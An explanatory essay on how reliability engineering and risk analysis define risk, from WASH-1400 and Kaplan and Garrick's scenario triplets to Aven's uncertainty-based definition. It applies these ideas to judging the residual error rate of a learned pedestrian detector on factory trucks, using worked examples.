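# Definitions of risk in reliability engineering and the acceptance of machine-learning error rates

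## What does an error rate measure, and how do reliability and risk differ from it?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a system that recognizes people in images, for instance, engineers collect labeled images and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting learned system can do things for which nobody knows how to write good rules, but it almost never gets every case right. Its developers therefore test it on cases that were not part of the training and report an error rate, which is the share of cases in a stated set for which the system gives a wrong output. Some errors usually remain after further training, correction and safeguards. The residual error rate is the error rate that remains when somebody has to decide whether to use the system.

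Two older disciplines bear on that decision. Reliability engineering studies how likely equipment is to do its job, and risk analysis studies the harm an activity may cause. Their terms are similar, but not identical, to those of machine learning.

An invented example helps distinguish error rate, reliability and risk. A factory moves goods on driverless trucks. Each truck has a camera and a learned detector that must detect people in the truck's path so that the truck can brake. Before the trucks enter service, engineers stage 10,000 encounters with a person in the path. The detector misses the person in 10 of them, so its error rate on this test is 0.1%.

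### The basic terms

Each of those encounters is a demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act correctly. A failure occurs when a system does not do what its users require, so every missed person is a failure of the detector. It is not necessarily a failure of the truck, which might have a pressure-sensitive bumper that stops it anyway.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French aerospace, rail and automotive engineers, distinguishes two meanings of "error". In dependability engineering, an error is a wrong internal state that may cause a failure. In machine learning, it is a mismatch between the system's output and the truth, which is the sense used in "error rate". Braking for a shadow would also be a detector error, but the 0.1% figure doesn't include such cases because every staged encounter involved a real person.

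Reliability is the probability that an item performs as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of demands. Suppose the detector's true chance of missing a person is 0.1% on every demand, independently of the others. The probability of completing 100 demands without a miss is then 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 1,000 demands, it is about 37%. Stating the system's reliability therefore requires specifying how long it must work and under what conditions, in addition to its error rate.

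A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is injury or damage. In the factory, the hazard is the heavy moving truck. The detector is one of the safeguards meant to keep the truck from hitting a person, and it injures nobody by itself.

Probability has more than one meaning. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body for risk researchers, distinguishes two that matter here. The first is how often an event occurs, or would occur, in many repetitions of the same situation. In this sense, the probability of a miss is the fraction of misses in an endless series of similar encounters. Nobody can observe an endless series, so the 10 misses in 10,000 are only an estimate of that probability.

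The other is knowledge-based probability (also called subjective probability), which expresses an assessor's degree of belief, given stated knowledge. The glossary explains it by comparison with an urn. If the factory's safety manager puts the probability of a miss at the next encounter at 0.001, the manager is as uncertain about that miss as about drawing the single red ball from an urn of 1,000. A colleague who knows that the lamps in one aisle have burned out could reasonably give a higher number for the same encounter. Risk researchers have long disagreed about whether risk should be based on either kind of probability.

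### How a fixed program can have an error rate

Reliability engineers developed many of their methods for physical parts, where chance is easy to picture. Two brake discs from the same batch will crack at different times, and a disc that holds one day can crack the next. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard "bathtub curve" of failure rates over a product's life. The rate starts high as manufacturing defects show up, settles at a roughly constant level during the useful life, and rises again as parts age.

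The truck's camera may age like this, but the detector does not. Once training ends and the engineers freeze the model, it is a fixed calculation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, an analysis of learned components for aircraft, spells out the consequence: an input that produces a wrong answer today will produce the same wrong answer at any later time. It may seem odd, then, to speak of a probability of failure at all. Pai's answer is that the probability belongs to the arrival of inputs. If each possible input x turns up with some probability Pr(x), then

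Pr(failure) = sum over all inputs x of wrong(x) × Pr(x)

where wrong(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Nothing about wrong(x) is random. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats the same quantity, the probability of misclassifying a random input, as the machine-learning version of an established engineering measure, the probability of failure on demand.

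Suppose that the factory's detector misses only people who crouch beside a pallet, that it misses them every time, and that 10 of the 10,000 staged encounters happened to involve crouching. If the engineers replay the same recordings, they will get the same 10 misses. If they move the trucks to a packing hall where one encounter in 50 involves someone crouching, the miss rate rises to 2%, twenty times the test figure, although the software has not changed. The detector will also miss a worker who crouches at the same spot every morning, every time, even though it detected people in 99.9% of the test encounters.

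The example shows where the uncertainty comes from, although real detectors have messier blind spots and no two camera images match pixel for pixel. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) divides this uncertainty in two. Assessors do not know which inputs trigger failures. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or understanding could reduce, for instance if the engineers tested many more postures. Assessors also cannot know which inputs will come next, such as who will step out from behind the next rack. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation between repetitions and is assumed to remain however much assessors learn.

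Delseny and colleagues call machine-learning models stochastic by nature and subject to random as well as systematic errors. This appears to conflict with Pai's account, but the two are mostly compatible because the chance enters through the training images. Those images are a sample, and a different sample would have produced a detector with different blind spots. Once trained, the detector is fixed, as Pai describes. Some learned systems, however, also involve chance when they run. Large language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time.

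Counting a system's faults is therefore a poor way to judge its reliability. Zhao cites Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

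### What the 0.1% leaves out

The packing hall gives one reason not to assume that a test result from one place holds in another. The factory would also want to know several things that the 0.1% figure doesn't show.

An error rate is an average over people, and detectors miss some people more often than others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari et al., 2025) tested eight detectors on images of about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors tended to do worse on people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. Hidden legs reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. At one setting, the best detector missed 8.1% of pedestrians overall, but its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found that miss rates were about 20%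 higher for children than for adults on average. Factory floors have few children, but people there do cross aisles side-on with their legs behind a pallet, and they are also the people a truck is likely to hit.

The rate also gives every miss the same weight, whatever the consequences. A miss while the truck creeps toward a worker who sees it and steps aside counts as much as one at full speed on a ramp. Delseny and colleagues note that the usual training objectives also do not distinguish kinds of error by their effect on safety, although failing to see a pedestrian can be catastrophic, while seeing one who is not there leads to needless hard braking.

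Risk also depends on exposure, which is how often the truck meets people. A single truck in a nearly empty warehouse might have two encounters a day, which at a miss rate of 0.1% means one miss in about 500 days. A fleet with 2,000 encounters a day would average two misses a day. Aircraft engineers account for exposure in their targets. In Pai's example, a system that watches for no-entry signs at airports is allowed 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights. The analysis halves this allowance, partly because an average flight passes two such signs.

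Finally, the staged encounters may not resemble those in the factory. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the mix of demands and conditions that a system meets in use. Zhao warns that testing with a different mix can bias the estimate. Delseny and colleagues expect a system to perform worse in service than on a dataset, because real conditions are more varied.

Clothing is a good illustration. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports night-time trials of automatic braking in three car models. The institute's standard test dummies wear black shirts and blue pants. In the new trials, researchers also dressed a dummy in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to those on roadway workers' outfits. Two of the three cars did not slow down for it, including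 one that had earned the second-highest grade in the institute's earlier night-time rating. The third car stopped in time in every trial but one.

The strips in that study were on black clothing, whereas real safety gear is usually bright orange or yellow. The American Automobile Association has since tested full high-visibility outfits in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time trials, up from none in similar tests in 2019. The outfits did not worsen performance by day, but at night their effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. If the factory's engineers staged their 10,000 encounters with colleagues in ordinary clothes, the 0.1% they measured may be a poor guide to performance on a night shift where workers wear reflective vests.

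### Why reliability is not risk

Better testing could fix part of this. The engineers could copy the factory's mix of postures, clothing and lighting, count the encounters per shift, and arrive at a sound estimate of the detector's reliability in that building. They would still not have an estimate of risk. As Paglioni and colleagues put it, risk includes a measure of consequences and reliability does not. (The formal definitions of risk differ, but all of them bring in consequences in some way.)

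The difference can reverse a decision. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, show this with a small power grid that has three possible states. The grid meets all demand with probability 0.89. With probability 0.10, a moderate blackout leaves 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unserved, and with probability 0.01, a severe blackout leaves 1,000 MWh unserved. The owner can afford to eliminate one of the two blackouts.

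Eisenberg and Alderson measure unreliability as the total probability of failure, counting any loss above 10 MWh as a failure. They measure risk as the expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. With no changes, the expected loss is 0.10 × 15 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.5 MWh.

| Choice | Total probability of failure | Expected loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.11 | 11.5 |
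| Eliminate the moderate blackout | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| Eliminate the severe blackout | 0.10 | 1.5 |

Two owners can have the same data, agree on every probability, and still have reason to eliminate different blackouts. Eliminating the moderate blackout makes failure eleven times rarer but barely changes the expected loss, so that suits an owner who cares about reliability. An owner who cares about expected loss should eliminate the rarer, more severe blackout instead.

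The two owners choose differently when the definition of failure treats a rare, severe failure the same as a mild one, and the severe failure is bad enough to outweigh its rarity. If only losses well above 15 MWh counted as failures, the moderate blackout would drop out of the reliability measure, and both owners would eliminate the severe one. If the severe blackout lost 100 MWh instead of 1,000, both would eliminate the moderate one.

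An error rate can have this problem because it counts every miss equally. Suppose nine of the detector's ten misses happened at walking pace and the tenth at full speed. Retraining that eliminated the nine would lower the error rate to 0.01% but leave the miss most likely to kill someone. Eliminating only the tenth would lower the rate to just 0.09%.

Reliability and safety can also differ in other ways. A truck that fails to start on half of all mornings is unreliable, but it can't run anyone over while it stands still. A detector can meet its specification on every demand and still leave people in danger if the specification requires it to detect people at five meters and a loaded truck needs eight meters to stop.

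TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, notes that an expected loss does not show whether it comes from many small losses or a few enormous ones. The town loses either nothing, 15 MWh or 1,000 MWh, so the grid's expected loss of 11.5 MWh never actually occurs. To plan for a severe blackout, the owner needs a list of the possible blackouts, with the probability and loss of each.

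## How did engineers come to define risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences?

Listing possible accidents, with the probability and loss of each, is difficult when none has happened. Nuclear engineers had this problem in the early 1970s. About 50 water-cooled commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had melted its fuel or released much radioactivity. A 1957 government study had estimated how bad an accident could be, but nobody at the time thought its likelihood could be calculated.

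In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of reactor accidents and their possible consequences, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His team of about 60 people took three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers often call WASH-1400, after its report number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now describes it as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, the name for this type of analysis.

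### Curves of frequency against deaths

Rasmussen's team broke rare reactor accidents down into failures common enough to have been recorded. Similarly, anyone can calculate the chance of 50 coin tosses in a row coming up heads as 0.5^50, or about one in 10^15, even though nobody has seen it happen. The team drew event trees, which start from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They calculated the probabilities for the branches using fault trees, which work backward from a system's failure to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it.

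Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor needs one of its two emergency pumps, and each pump fails to start on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a flood that stops both, they fail together about once in 925 demands. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Earlier analyses had often produced failure estimates too low to be consistent with experience, so Rasmussen's team put a great deal of effort into analyzing such dependencies.

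The team put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The most likely core melt would kill nobody, but a large release in bad weather near a city could kill many people. The team therefore calculated the outcome for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population, with these results:

| Deaths soon after the accident | Probability per reactor per year |
|---|---|
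| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

The team plotted such figures as curves, with the number of deaths on one axis and the frequency of accidents at least that deadly on the other, alongside curves for plane crashes, fires and dam failures. It estimated that, for 100 reactors, an accident with 1,000 or more deaths was about as likely as a meteorite strike with the same toll, at one in a million per year. The team did not call this risk acceptable, because it thought a broader part of society should decide that. It said the probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of about four.

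### What the Lewis committee found

After a long controversy over the study, the commission asked a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended its wider use. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain its error ranges were too narrow.

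Their main example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail, given that a single rod fails with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 comes with the failure of all the others, the answer is one in a million. The team took these two figures as limits and chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the limits on that scale, and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the limits is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher than the team's figure.

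Rasmussen's team had also examined only two reactors in detail. It applied the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

Lewis told *Nuclear Reactors*, a television program from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that WASH-1400 understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which draws on reviews for the electricity industry's research institute. Even so, the comparison concludes that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small.

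The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the committee's findings. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, and it told its staff to state the curves' wide uncertainty whenever they used them. It still supported wider use of the method.

### Three questions and a list

Two consulting engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), then proposed a definition of risk that would cover both the curves and the doubts about them. Their paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, appeared in the first issue of the Society for Risk Analysis's journal. The society had set up its own committee to define risk. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author define risk in his own way.

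Kaplan and Garrick begin by distinguishing risk from uncertainty and from hazard. An heir who doesn't know whether a legacy is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk, because risk also requires a possible loss. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions:

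1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it happens, what are the consequences?

Each possible accident gives one answer to all three, which they write as a triplet (s, p, x). Here s is a scenario, p its probability and x a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A short version of the list for the factory with the driverless trucks might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the factory has at most one such accident a year.

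| Scenario (s) | Probability in a year (p) | Working days lost (x) | Probability of losing at least this many days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bumps a worker at walking pace | 0.100 | 2 | 0.131 |
| Truck knocks a worker down | 0.030 | 60 | 0.031 |
| Truck kills a worker on the ramp | 0.001 | 6,000 | 0.001 |

(Counting a death as 6,000 lost days is a convention from occupational statistics. Rasmussen's team described it but kept deaths, illnesses and property damage apart, because people disagree about the value of a life.)

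The last column gives the probability of a loss at least as large as the one in each row. To calculate it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. Plotted against damage, these sums form a descending staircase. Each scenario is a category, since trucks can knock people down at many speeds and with many results. Finer categories would make the steps smaller, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the staircase and call it the risk curve. The curves in WASH-1400 are of this kind.

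### Why not multiply probability by consequence?

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They find the common definition, probability times consequence, misleading because multiplication can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. For a list of scenarios, the common definition gives the expected loss, which for the factory is 0.2 + 1.8 + 6 = 8 working days a year.

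Consider two systems. System A injures one person every year. System B injures 100 people at once, on average once in a hundred years.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries per year | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency of accidents with at least one injury | 1 per year | 0.01 per year |
| Frequency of accidents with at least ten injuries | 0 | 0.01 per year |
| Chance of ten years without an injury | 0 | About 90% |

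The two systems have the same expected loss, but a manager would respond to them in almost entirely different ways. System A needs a first-aid room, while System B needs a plan for 100 casualties in one afternoon. The operator of System A will notice the problem within a year and can soon see whether a repair has helped. The operator of System B will probably see no accidents in ten years and may conclude that the system is safe. If a repair halved the frequency of System B's accidents, it would take centuries of records to detect the change.

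Rasmussen's team had already noticed the difficulty. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, the team formally defined risk as frequency times magnitude, but noted that society generally views a single accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years less favorably than one death a year. The team also published whole curves rather than products alone, so its results were closer to Kaplan and Garrick's definition than to its own.

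Expected loss is a good predictor of total harm across many independent systems. A company with 10,000 independent copies of System B would have about 100 accidents and 10,000 injuries in a typical year, and the total would rarely be far from that. This requires the copies to fail independently, but copies of one learned detector share the same blind spots.

A decision-maker can also keep a single number and still treat large accidents as worse by giving each outcome a weight, or utility. If the weight is the square of the number of people injured, System A scores 1 per year and System B scores 0.01 × 100² = 100. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, show that the triplets fit into the standard theory of choice based on such weights. Kaplan and Garrick accept the weighting but warn that it loses a lot of information. The score of 100 depends on an attitude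 to large accidents that other people may not share, and nobody can recover the two curves from the scores. They wonder whether it would be better to show people both curves and ask if the difference is worth its price.

### A probability distribution over an unknown frequency

Kaplan and Garrick observe that anyone who presents a risk curve will be asked, "How confident are you in the curve?" They cite the Lewis committee, which had asked the same question. The question is awkward if the probabilities in the curve already express the analyst's confidence, because the analyst then seems to have to say how confident they are in that confidence.

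They resolve this by reserving the word "probability" for a degree of belief and calling the result of many repetitions, real or imagined, a "frequency". An analyst can then assign a probability distribution to an unknown frequency.

For example, most people would give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of an ordinary coin. They would say the same of a bent coin if they did not know which side the bend favors. But if asked what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, they would be almost certain of a figure near 50% for the ordinary coin and very unsure for the bent one. This difference appears in a distribution over the frequency of heads but not in the single probability of 0.5.

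In their second-level definition of risk, Kaplan and Garrick therefore replace each probability p with a distribution p(φ) over the scenario's frequency φ:

R = {(s₁, p₁(φ₁), x₁), …, (s_N, p_N(φ_N), x_N)}

The damage can also have a distribution. The analyst then draws a family of risk curves instead of one. For each level of damage, for example, the analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency is no higher than the value on the 90% curve.

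The factory's detector, which missed 10 people in 10,000 staged encounters, makes a simple worked case. Let φ be the share of misses in an endless series of such encounters. Suppose that before the test the engineers considered every value of φ from 0 to 1 equally plausible. This starting belief is the prior, and here it is uniform. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating it with evidence E:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

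The new belief in each value of φ is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that value were true, then divided by p(E) so that the total is 1. With 10 misses and 9,990 detections, the probability of the evidence is proportional to φ^10 × (1 − φ)^9990. A uniform prior does not change the shape of this function, so the result is a Beta(11, 9991) distribution.

The distribution's mean is 11 / (11 + 9,991), or about 0.11%, which is also the probability the engineers should give to a miss at the next encounter. The mean is slightly above the measured 0.10% because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra miss and one extra detection. The 95th percentile is about 0.17%, so the engineers can be 95% sure the true frequency is no higher than that. For a fleet with 2,000 encounters a day, the middle 90% of the distribution corresponds to an average of about 1.2 to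 3.4 misses a day.

The same measured error rate can leave much more or less doubt, depending on the size of the test:

| Test result | Measured error rate | Mean of the distribution | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| 10 misses in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| 100 misses in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

This calculation accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and assumes that the staged encounters are representative of those in the factory. If workers crouch more often in the factory than in the tests, more staged tests will narrow the distribution around the wrong value. The control-rod estimate had a similar weakness, because the doubt was about which model to use. An engineer can widen the distribution to allow for such doubts, but has to judge by how much.

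### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Critics of WASH-1400 also objected that no list of accidents is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a critic who accepts the scenarios on the list and worries only about the missing ones, so no amount of careful work will satisfy that critic. Lewis and colleagues agreed that completeness in the mathematical sense is impossible.

Kaplan and Garrick reply that the objection applies to every alternative. If a country decides against reactors, whatever it does instead can also go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen. This is true, but some options may carry more unforeseen risk than others. A factory owner, for example, has decades of experience with the mistakes of human drivers but very little with those of learned detectors.

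Their other reply is to add a category called "other" to the list, containing every scenario not listed elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete, and the critic's worry becomes a question of how probable that category is. Kaplan and Garrick propose using Bayes' theorem to answer it. They point out that analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no "other" scenario has occurred yet, because they would have listed it if it had.

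Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors, without a core melt. Suppose three assessors use this record to estimate how often an unlisted scenario will melt a core. If the true frequency is φ per reactor-year, the probability of no such event in 300 reactor-years is e^(−300φ). The assessors all start from an exponential prior, in which low frequencies are more plausible than high ones, but they disagree about its mean. After updating on the record, an assessor who starts with a mean of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year ends with a mean of 1 in 1,300.

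| Mean frequency per year before the evidence | Mean after 300 years without an event | 95th percentile after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 430 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,300 | 1 in 6,800 |

The most pessimistic assessor's estimate has changed a lot, while the most optimistic assessor's has hardly changed. The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 50, almost entirely because the assessors started with different priors. Bringing the estimates within a factor of two would take almost 20,000 reactor-years without an event.

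A clean record is good evidence against high frequencies. If the true frequency were 1 in 30 per year, 300 years without an event would be almost impossible. But the chance of such a record would be 74% at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and 99% at 1 in 20,000, so the record barely helps distinguish these two frequencies. Kaplan later made the same point about laboratory animals. If 100 of them receive a dose and none falls ill, the experiment rules out high illness rates but does not determine the true rate. Lewis and colleagues likewise wrote that the absence of core melts gives at best an upper limit on their frequency.

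Another problem with the "other" category is that its record is clean by definition, because analysts name each surprise after it occurs and move it to the main list. An industry with a new kind of accident every ten years would have the same clean record in this category as one with no surprises. Counting how many past accidents were missing from the lists of their day would be more informative. The clean record also contains no information about damage, which a triplet needs as well as a frequency.

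Adding the category is still useful because it makes an assessor estimate numerically how likely the unlisted scenarios are, and colleagues can then challenge that estimate. If the assessor believes that unlisted scenarios are as likely as all the listed ones together, there is little point in calculating the likelihoods of the listed ones to three decimal places.

### Risk depends on what the observer knows

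Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If someone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, while people who knew about the snake would have said yes. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer. They reject the phrase "perceived risk" because it implies that an absolute risk also exists, which in their view is always someone else's perceived risk.

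Knowledge can also reduce the danger itself. A driver who knows about a hole around the next corner slows down, so Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard. In the factory, if the detector's vendor knows that it misses people who crouch and the manager does not, they should assess the risk differently even though the software is the same. Once the manager learns of the blind spot, he or she should raise the estimate, and can then lower it by keeping the trucks out of the packing hall.

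Kaplan and Garrick don't think this makes risk a matter of taste. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they hold that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. But that information has to include everything that shaped their priors. The members of the Lewis committee heard the same testimony for a year. Some concluded that unidentified accident sequences could raise the estimated risk by a small multiple at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify so much confidence for a system as complex as a reactor. Kaplan and Garrick could answer that the members had different background knowledge, but that is true of any two experts.

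They also insist that a lack of data is no reason to avoid probability, since they see no alternative. Later researchers, including Terje Aven, objected that a probability can look equally precise whether the knowledge behind it is strong or weak.

### No risk is acceptable by itself

Kaplan and Garrick also think that "What is the acceptable risk?" is the wrong question, partly because risks cannot always be ranked from smallest to largest. System A has more accidents but System B has larger ones, so their curves cross and neither is lower throughout.

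Their main reason is that nobody sensible would accept any risk without getting something in return. People choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks. The risk of the best option is acceptable, and the risks of the other options are unacceptable, even if they are smaller.

Suppose human drivers in the factory injure four workers a year, and driverless trucks would injure one at the same cost. If these are the only options, the trucks' risk is acceptable. Now suppose a cheap bumper would prevent half of the remaining injuries. The trucks without the bumper become unacceptable, although the detector's error rate hasn't changed. On this view, an error rate can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only by comparing the available alternatives.

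The argument works best when the same person gets both the benefits and the harm. In a factory, the owner saves on wages, but the workers who walk the aisles bear the risk. They could reasonably refuse the option with the best overall mix of benefits and harm. Some current acceptance rules therefore also limit the risk to any one person.

### The usual definition in technical standards

Borgonovo and colleagues call Kaplan and Garrick's definition one of the pillars of risk analysis, and NASA's risk management handbook uses the triplets. Technical standards usually define risk more briefly. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standards organizations' guide to writing safety standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

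"Combined" need not mean "multiplied", so a list or a curve also fits the definition. The definition also uses the probability of harm rather than of a wrong output, so the detector's 0.1% is only one of the figures needed to estimate that probability.

But unlike Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition, it does not require a distribution over an unknown frequency. Two engineers could both base their calculations on a miss rate of 0.1%, even if one had seen 1 miss in 1,000 encounters and the other had seen 100 in 100,000. The first can rule out only rates above about 0.47%, while the second can rule out those above about 0.12%.

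## Why did some risk researchers put uncertainty in place of probability?

Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition would distinguish those two engineers, because the one with 100,000 encounters has a narrower distribution over the miss rate. But if both engineers had staged every encounter in good light, with colleagues in ordinary clothes, neither distribution would show that.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, sees gaps like this as a reason to replace probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk. In *On how to define, understand and describe risk* (2010), he argues that analysts who go straight to probabilities can easily overlook important uncertainties.

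### What a probability can hide

*A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) gives an example from the offshore oil industry. In it, an analyst in the 1970s has to state the probability that a diver will develop health problems from the work over the next 30 years. There is no strong evidence of such problems at the time, so the analyst says 1%. Many divers did in fact become seriously ill. The 1% may have been an honest summary of the analyst's beliefs, but it didn't show how little anyone understood about the effects of diving.

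In the other example, the managers of an oil installation worry that critical equipment is deteriorating. The maintenance department plans a special program to deal with the problem, and the analysts use historical data to put the probability of a leak at 10%. That figure assumes the program will work, and it doesn't take the managers' worry into account. But as a field ages, its wells produce more water and corrosive gas, and operators add chemicals to cope. All of these can weaken the equipment in new ways.

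Aven also gives the example of a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, whose neighbors are less than a kilometer away. In a simplified calculation with illustrative numbers, the probability of a gas release is 0.005. The gas then ignites immediately with probability 0.3, in which case nobody is close enough to be hurt. If it doesn't, it may drift and ignite later, with probability 0.2, causing either a fire that kills 5 people (probability 0.4) or an explosion that kills 10 (probability 0.6).

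P(5 deaths) = 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.00028

P(10 deaths) = 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00042

The expected number of deaths is 0.0056. If the analysts had assumed that escaping gas always ignites at once, the same calculation would have given zero.

The plant's actual risk assessment made this assumption for one scenario, in which a passing ship hits a tanker at the quay, as the risk researcher Jan Erik Vinnem, whom Aven cites, pointed out. Vinnem also compared the plant's first assessment, made before the engineering studies began, with a later one that included engineering details. The estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high in the later assessment.

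### Eleven definitions in three categories

Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, lists eleven definitions from the literature and sorts them into three categories:

- **Risk as a concept** is what people face, whether or not anybody has assessed it.
- **Risk as a modeled quantity** is a number that exists within a model, such as the share of misses in an endless series of similar encounters.
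- **A risk description** is what an assessor reports, such as an estimate of that share or a knowledge-based probability.

The definitions themselves form four groups.

| Group | Definitions of risk | Aven's category |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | Expected loss; expected disutility (the average of the losses, weighted by how much the decision-maker minds them) | Modeled quantity or description |
| Probability and consequences | A measure of the probability and severity of harm; the combination of probability and extent of consequences; Kaplan and Garrick's triplets | Modeled quantity or description |
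| Events or consequences | An event or situation with something of human value at stake and an uncertain outcome; an uncertain consequence for something people value | Concept |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainty of outcome; the effect of uncertainty on objectives; events and consequences combined with uncertainty about them; uncertainty about and severity of consequences | Concept |

Where the table gives two categories, the choice depends on what "probability" means. Expected loss is a modeled quantity if the probabilities are frequencies, and a description if they are degrees of belief. (Aven treats expected disutility only as a description, because its probabilities are degrees of belief.)

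Aven holds that only a concept can serve as the general definition of risk. People face risk when they drive a car, even if nobody has modeled the trip or assigned a probability to a crash. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) adds that a general definition based on probability cannot use degrees of belief if it is also to cover people who express uncertainty in other ways, so it would have to use frequencies. But a frequency requires repetition, and nobody can define an endless series of repetitions of one terrorist attack.

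Kaplan and Garrick could reject the first step because they hold that risk is always relative to an observer. On their account, the man who didn't know about the rattlesnake in his mailbox faced little risk. Few people would say that after the snake had bitten him, so Aven's definition fits ordinary speech better here.

However, Aven's definition still involves an observer. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary defines uncertainty as a person or group not knowing a true value or the future consequences of an activity. So uncertainty also requires someone who lacks this knowledge, even if they have never thought about it.

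### Events, consequences and uncertainty

Aven's own definition has three parts:

Risk = (A, C, U)

A stands for the events that might occur, C for their consequences, and U for the uncertainty about both. In the factory with the driverless trucks, A could be the detector missing a person. C is whatever follows, which might be nothing, a bruise or a death. U is the fact that nobody knows whether the detector will miss someone, or what will happen if it does. The definition contains no numbers. When the particular events matter less, Flage and colleagues shorten it to (C, U).

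Aven and the German sociologist Ortwin Renn also defined risk in words, as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" that an activity may have for things people care about. Severity means the size or intensity of the consequences, and the things people care about can include money and the environment as well as lives.

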